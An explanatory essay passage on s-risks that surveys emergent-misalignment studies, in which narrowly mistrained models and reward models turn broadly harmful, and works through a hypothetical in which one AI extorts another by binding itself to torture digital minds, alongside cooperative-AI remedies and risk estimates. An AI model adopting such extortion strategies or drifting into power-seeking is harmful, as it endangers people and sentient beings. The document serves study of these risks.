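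Other researchers have found the same effect with different training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41%. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) is closer to the 2019 bug because it studies reward models. After training on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful one counted as better, reward models also preferred harmful answers to general questions. Reward models trained only to prefer the politer of two sound answers did not. A company that used a corrupted reward model to train a chatbot could therefore get a partly reversed signal without any sign error in its code.

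Researchers disagree about why this happens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than in one narrow area. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular idea that the model switches to an evil personality. They tested twelve combinations of models and training data and found that answers were worse for questions closer to the training examples, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between this distance and "evilness" was −0.73, but they calculated it from averages of up to twenty questions, which usually makes a correlation look stronger. Changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the effect by about half.

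The type of bad behaviour varies too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions the objection that training only on narrow data doesn't reflect how companies train their models, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data.

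These experiments show that a small amount of bad training can make a helpful model harmful in ways its developers didn't choose. None of the models acted to maximize suffering, and the claim that a near miss could lead to astronomical suffering is still based on theory.

### A threat as a game

An AI system might threaten to cause suffering even if causing it is not one of its goals. The argument comes from game theory and the history of human conflict. The figures below are invented.

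Suppose two AI systems, A and B, run neighbouring settlements in space. A wants only energy, while B also cares about suffering. A demands ten units of B's energy and threatens to create a million digital minds in agony if B refuses. (This assumes that such minds can suffer.) A uses one unit to prepare the threat and would use two more to carry it out. B would give up as many as 50 units to prevent the agony.

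| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens and B pays | 9 | −10 |
| A threatens, B refuses, and A backs down | −1 | 0 |
| A threatens, B refuses, and A carries out the threat | −3 | −50 |

If neither system can bind itself, the threat is not credible. Once B has refused, A would only lose two more units by creating the minds, so A backs down. B can predict this and refuse, and if A can predict the refusal, it won't make the threat.

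Now suppose A can alter its own code so that it must punish a refusal, and can prove this to B. B would lose 50 units by refusing and only ten by complying, so it complies. If B had first made itself unable to comply, and A knew this, A would lose three units by making a binding threat and gain nothing, so it would leave B alone. In the worst case, both bind themselves before either learns what the other has done. A then loses three units, B loses 50, and a million minds suffer even though neither system wanted them to.

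In practice, each side may have to guess what the other will do. If A has bound itself to carry out the threat and thinks B will give in with probability *p*, the threat is worth 9*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to A on average. This is positive whenever *p* is above 25%, so even a target that refuses 70% of the time is worth threatening. If B hasn't bound itself, it should give in when it thinks A is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat, because its expected loss from refusing (more than 20% of 50) is then greater than the 10 it would lose by giving in.

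Repeated threats make refusal more attractive. Giving in five times would be as bad for B as letting A carry out the threat once, so if B expects six demands, it should refuse the first, provided that A then stops making threats. But the 50 units measure only how much B cares. The minds would feel the pain, and they didn't consent to A's threat or to B's refusal. A would be using their agony as a means, as Matt does with Greta's, so this would be agential suffering and would count as torture under the philosophers' definition.

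The threat works because B is compassionate. Yudkowsky warns that if a system with human values can be blackmailed, the most effective threat against it is the outcome it considers worst. Human rulers, including the fanatical regime with prison camps in space described earlier, could use the same method.

### Why rational opponents fight

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments go to war when both sides lose something by fighting and could instead agree on the likely result. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each between 30 and 70. But if each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both.

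Fearon's main explanations were that governments have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff about it, and that they can't always trust each other to keep an agreement. Both problems occur in the game above. A doesn't know how likely B is to give in, and B has a reason to seem more stubborn than it is. B also can't be sure that A won't return with another demand.

DiGiovanni thinks the same causes of conflict would apply to advanced AI systems, to the extent that they behave like the rational players of game theory. AI systems might have an advantage over governments because they could let each other inspect their code. That could prevent a war caused by bluffing, but it would also help a system prove that its threat was binding.

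### Cooperative AI and surrogate goals

Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to help AI systems reach agreements and avoid destructive conflict. One branch studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose the players instead submit programs to play for them, and both choose a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. The programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

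This mathematical result depends on conditions that might not hold. Two programs designed to cooperate could fail to do so because their code differs slightly, although later versions of the idea tolerate more variation. Each side would also need to know that the code it inspected was the code the other side was running.

Even with perfect information, two systems might fail to agree. One system's standard of fairness may require an equal split, while the other's gives more to the side that contributed more, and both may refuse offers that don't meet their standard. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies should coordinate, because systems trained separately may have incompatible standards. Companies racing to build the first advanced system have little incentive to spend time on this.

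Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018, would make threats less harmful when they are carried out. B's designers would give it an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing the existence of platinum spheres of one exact size. B would give up as much to prevent a sphere as to prevent the million tormented minds. If making a sphere took no more of A's resources than creating the minds, A could threaten to make a sphere instead and expect the same gain. If the negotiations failed, A would still lose three units, but it would have made a platinum sphere instead of the tormented minds.

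In game theory, this is an example of a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how representatives negotiate that leaves every party at least as well off as before. A loses nothing by accepting the substitute, so B doesn't have to rely on A's goodwill. But a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, so B may still have to hand over ten units of energy.

B must care enough about spheres that A doesn't go back to threatening the minds, but not so much that B becomes a more profitable target or might neglect its real work to hunt for platinum. A must also believe that B really has the extra goal, and it may suspect a trick because B's designers have an obvious reason to pretend.

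Yudkowsky discusses a similar decoy and thinks the simplest version would fail. A system able to redesign itself would notice that anyone who might cause the decoy event would do so only because the system dislikes it. The system could remove that incentive by leaving the dislike out of its next version, but its real values would then become the target again. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the system has some reason to keep disliking it, but then its designers must stop it from spending too much effort preventing the event.

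Surrogate goals also work only if the threatener is using suffering to get something else and will accept a harmless substitute for it. They would do nothing to stop a ruler who tortures people because he thinks they deserve it.

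## How likely a future of vast suffering is

Effort spent on bans, moratoriums and surrogate goals is wasted if the futures they guard against were never going to happen. How likely those futures are depends heavily on what counts as one. A long future could contain an enormous amount of suffering even if almost everyone in it was happy, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones. Or the suffering could outweigh everything good in that future.

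In its article *S-risks*, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours says there will very likely be some suffering in the future, potentially far more than has existed so far. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely.

### A small rate over a long time

Suppose ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and one in a million of them is being tortured. With 10,000 victims at any time, this future would contain 10^13 years of torture, nearly three times the total number of years humans have lived so far. That total is about 3.5 × 10^12 years, based on the Population Reference Bureau's estimate of 117 billion births and the average lifespan of thirty years used earlier.

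A torture rate of one in a million is not pessimistic. In 2014, North Korea's political camps alone held more than ten prisoners for every million people on Earth, though guards did not torture every prisoner constantly.

Whether 10^13 years of torture would count as astronomical suffering depends on how much weight one gives to animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that about 10,000 times as many vertebrates as humans are alive today. If there have been that many for 500 million years, which is a very crude assumption, they have lived about 4 × 10^22 years in total. Someone who thinks fish suffer a great deal may conclude that the tortured humans would add little to past suffering, while someone who thinks fish feel nothing will see a much larger increase.

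The number of future people matters even more. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) quotes estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that differ by a factor of 10^31. The table applies the same rate of torture to each estimate, assuming that people live 80 years.

| Expected number of future people | Years of torture | Compared with all human life so far |
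|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (humans stay on Earth) | 8 × 10^9 | About 1/440 |
| 10^18 (lowest figure allowing for space settlement or digital minds) | 8 × 10^13 | About 23 times as much |
| 10^45 (highest figure) | 8 × 10^40 | About 2 × 10^28 times as much |

Schmidt and Barrett advise treating these estimates with "a heavy grain of salt". A rate of one in a million is enough to produce a vast total under every estimate except the lowest, even before counting any animals that people take with them.

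All of this assumes the rate stays the same. If the rate halved every century in the billion-year example, the total would be only about two million years of torture, most of it in the first two centuries. DiGiovanni thinks future people may well eliminate most familiar kinds of severe suffering without our help, because they will have better technology and probably some wish to use it. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) accepts that suffering may shrink relative to happiness but points out that the total could still rise if the population grows quickly enough.

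### Permanent states

Suffering dominates a civilisation only if a large share of its members suffer severely for a long time, so the torture of one person in a million would not be enough.

Suppose that in each century there is a 0.1% chance of entering a terrible state that never ends, such as a worldwide version of North Korea's government, and a 1% chance of entering a safe state that never ends. Otherwise things go on as before. The terrible state accounts for one-eleventh of the combined 1.1% chance, so the probability of eventually ending up in it is about 9%. In general, if the chance per century is *t* for the terrible state and *s* for the safe one, that probability is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

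If civilisation has no safe state to reach and a constant 0.1% chance per century of entering the terrible state, it is eventually certain to enter it. The chance of having avoided it after *n* centuries is 0.999^*n*, which falls to a half after about 69,000 years and to less than one in 20,000 after a million. If the chance instead halves every century, from 0.1% to 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, the total risk is only about 0.2%, however long civilisation lasts.

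The same risk in the first century can thus lead to a total risk of 0.2%, 9% or 100%, so a low risk per century isn't reassuring by itself, but a long future doesn't make disaster inevitable either. The calculation doesn't show which case we are in, because I made up the figures and nobody has a record of permanent states from which to estimate the real ones. It also assumes that such states are possible, which depends on the technologies discussed in the section on North Korea.

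If there were also a 1% chance of extinction each century, the terrible state would come first only about 5% of the time. Schmidt and Barrett note that people who care about the very distant future usually have to assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction becomes very low. If the risk stays high, humans will probably be gone within a few thousand years, which would rule out most of the good futures people hope for and most of the terrible ones.

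The terrible state can matter even if it is temporary. Suppose there is no safe state, but civilisation has a 1% chance of escaping a terrible government each century. Each period of misery would last 10,000 years on average, and civilisation would spend about 9% of its time in one, or about 90 million years out of a billion.

### What future people will want

The main argument for optimism, which MacAskill makes in *What We Owe the Future*, is that people often pursue good things because they are good but hardly ever pursue bad things because they are bad. Nearly everyone wants to be happy, many people also want others to be happy, and sadists are rare. As people gain more control over the world, it should therefore contain more of what they want, so MacAskill concludes that the future will probably be good on balance.

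Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare future people's values with the values we would have if we could think about morality for a very long time. If future people think carefully about morality, they may well reach those same values, since they will know more than we do and have more time. If they don't, their values may drift, but there are vastly more ways to be indifferent to what we care about than to want its exact opposite. A civilisation whose values had drifted would therefore be much more likely to cover planets with sculptures than with torture chambers.

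They also argue that a small effort to create happiness could offset a lot of suffering. A civilisation might use most of its energy to run digital workers and a small part to run minds designed to be as happy as possible. The happy minds could produce far more happiness per unit of energy than the workers produce misery, because the workers would be designed to get things done rather than to suffer.

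To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 99% of the energy runs slightly miserable workers, who produce 99 units of suffering. Another 0.9% runs blissful minds, and sadists use the last 0.1% to run minds in agony. If these blissful and agonised minds are designed to produce a thousand times as much happiness or suffering per unit of energy as the workers, they produce 900 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering. Total happiness then exceeds total suffering by 900 units to 199, but the sadists cause about half of the suffering with 0.1% of the energy.

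Whether this future is good on balance depends on how much more suffering should count than happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate of four to ten times as much. The happiness outweighs the suffering at four times, but falls far short at ten. Someone who thinks no happiness can make up for agony would reject this future outright, for reasons given in the section on Omelas.

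Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could be devastating if future people don't care about the victims. They also modelled a future in which today's world, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals, is extended into space. The result was good if they weighted each being by its number of neurons and bad if they used the square root of that number. Using the square root raises a mouse's weight from about 1/1,200 of a human's to about 1/35, so the suffering of wild animals on other planets becomes much more important. They say several of the model's other assumptions are uncertain enough to reverse the result again. Taking all the arguments together, they still conclude that settling space would be good according to most of the moral views they consider, though not an overwhelming majority.

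### Suffering that nobody wanted

People can cause enormous suffering without wanting any of it. Baumann says that people tend to choose the cheapest solution to a problem, whether or not it hurts anyone, as they did when they used factory farming to produce cheap meat. Better technology might provide cheap solutions that hurt nobody, but he thinks this is far from certain. The argument from motives also doesn't cover wars and threats, in which people cause suffering they would have preferred to avoid.

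Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that there are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every human alive, and that the average life on a factory farm is probably bad for the animal. If fish can suffer, then most of the beings in human care may already have lives that are not worth living, even though very few farmers are sadists. This is the best evidence against the argument from motives, because it comes from a real civilisation whose members mostly mean well.

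Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals seem to be the two largest sources of misery today, and arguably nobody intends either. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that this evidence can support either side. It could mean that good intentions matter less than optimists think, or that most of today's misery would disappear if people paid attention to it. But people know about factory farms and choose to keep them, so it is debatable whether the suffering there is unintended.

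He adds that free and equal digital minds could protect themselves, but small, simple ones might have nothing to bargain with and no way to leave.

Anthis thinks the improvement in values that optimists often cite has mostly helped a narrow range of beings, and that some of it happened because it was profitable. Material progress hasn't clearly made people happier. A long-running survey of Americans has found little change in happiness since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

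Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives further reasons for doubt. We got our values from modern society, so we would naturally think them better than older ones. Liberal values may also have spread because liberal countries won wars or because those values suited industrial economies. If so, they might not survive in a world where machines did all the work.

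The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they each walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of both, they might disagree much more about what to do next.

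The argument from motives convinces me that a galaxy full of torture chambers is unlikely. It reassures me much less about a galaxy full of neglected workers, and hardly at all about the total amount of suffering, which can be vast even if happiness far exceeds it.

### Published estimates

Most published figures concern something related to s-risks, such as permanent dictatorship or the overall value of the future.

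| Source | Estimate | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts another thousand | Personal guess |
| Saad | 45% chance that people run thousands of large simulations containing conscious minds, if technology keeps advancing for another century | Multiplied his own guesses together |
| Anthis | Expected value of human expansion highly negative in about 30% of calculations, weakly negative in 40% and weakly positive in 30% | Scored a list of arguments and combined the scores in several ways |
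| MacAskill | Over 80% chance of surviving this century, but less than 10% of the best feasible value if we do | Personal judgement, citing surveys and forecasts about survival |
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction much less likely than extinction | Guess, without a figure |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks much less likely than extinction | General judgement, without a figure |

Anthis's 30% is the share of his calculations in which the average over all possible futures came out very bad. This is different from the chance of a terrible future, because one enormous but unlikely disaster could make the average very bad. He says readers should be very skeptical of such estimates.

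MacAskill's figures also need care, because a future can fall far short of the best possible one without containing much suffering. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the chance that we survive this century, meaning that we avoid a future with almost no value, from the expected value of the future if we survive. MacAskill illustrates these with 80% and 10%. Making survival certain would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (90% of 80%), 36 times as much. MacAskill says a future that is wonderful by today's standards could still score very low on this scale.

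MacAskill has changed his mind about the second figure. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after hearing arguments that people with different values might trade and compromise, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. His estimate changed tenfold in three years without any new data about the future, which indicates how uncertain these numbers are.

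There is more agreement that the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction. Even DiGiovanni, who wants more people to work on s-risks, accepts this. He mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: we have no direct evidence of anything like them, and most agents have aims other than causing suffering. But a civilisation will have no earlier example to learn from when it first becomes able to cause suffering on that scale.

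Baumann warns against adding up too few possibilities, because s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, including some nobody has thought of. Ten independent causes, each with a 0.5% chance, would give about a 4.9% chance of at least one. If the ten always occurred together because a single event such as a world war triggered them all, that chance would be only 0.5%.

A future of vast suffering could matter more than extinction even if it were much less likely. If extinction were a hundred times as likely, someone who thought vast suffering more than a hundred times as bad would still worry more about the suffering.

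### Whether anyone can change the odds

Knowing the odds wouldn't help much if nobody could predict what would improve them, an objection DiGiovanni discusses as "cluelessness". The chance of an s-risk may depend on details that people today can't know, and a small improvement that seems likely to grow over time could instead fade or do harm.

His discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, shows how hard it is to predict these effects. Success could stop an indifferent AI system from running huge numbers of suffering minds, but it could also give a cruel ruler reliable control of a powerful system. Partial success could lead to the near misses described in the previous section. He concludes that alignment work probably isn't a dependable way to reduce s-risks.

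MacAskill reports that many people who work on s-risks have decided they are clueless about how to reduce them. This is one reason he suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority, though he says he is far from certain.

The usual reply is that lock-in could make some effects of our actions permanent, though most will probably disappear. A reform with a 10% chance of being undone each century has about a one in 38,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. But if the world will enter one of several permanent states fairly soon, we only need to predict how our actions will affect which one it enters.

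Using the earlier figures, suppose a treaty halves the risk of a terrible state for one century, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and then lapses. If the risk per century would otherwise stay constant, the total risk falls only from 9.09% to 9.05%. If it would otherwise halve every century, the total falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. Either way, the treaty prevents a terrible future in roughly one case in 2,000. If the risk per century would otherwise stay constant and the treaty lasts as long as it is needed, the total falls to about 4.8%, a reduction nearly a hundred times as large.

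Schmidt and Barrett think that institutions sometimes last long enough to matter. The American constitution still constrains what the government can do, and countries where a small elite controls the economy often develop political systems that protect that elite. They consider it plausible that good institutions could help people for several thousand years, but say that claims about millions of years depend on more controversial assumptions.

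The reply from lock-in also requires people to recognise which permanent states are dangerous. DiGiovanni admits that this could be very difficult, and that the world might slide into a bad state gradually instead of through a single preventable event. He suggests that it may be safer to leave future people better prepared, since they will know more than we do about the dangers they face. One way to do this is to encourage a norm against taking risks with extreme suffering. Baumann agrees that future people will know more, but warns that they may not care enough, or that it may be too late for them to change course.

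Some people say that we should simply make sure humanity survives, since our descendants can always decide not to settle space if it looks like a bad idea. Anthis finds this circular, because the worry was that our descendants would use their power badly. He adds that a civilisation has no easy way to shut itself down, especially after sending out self-replicating probes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, though much more optimistic about the future, also think the benefit of leaving the decision to our descendants is small, because the people most likely to decide against settling space would probably have settled it fairly humanely, while indifferent or malicious rulers would go ahead.
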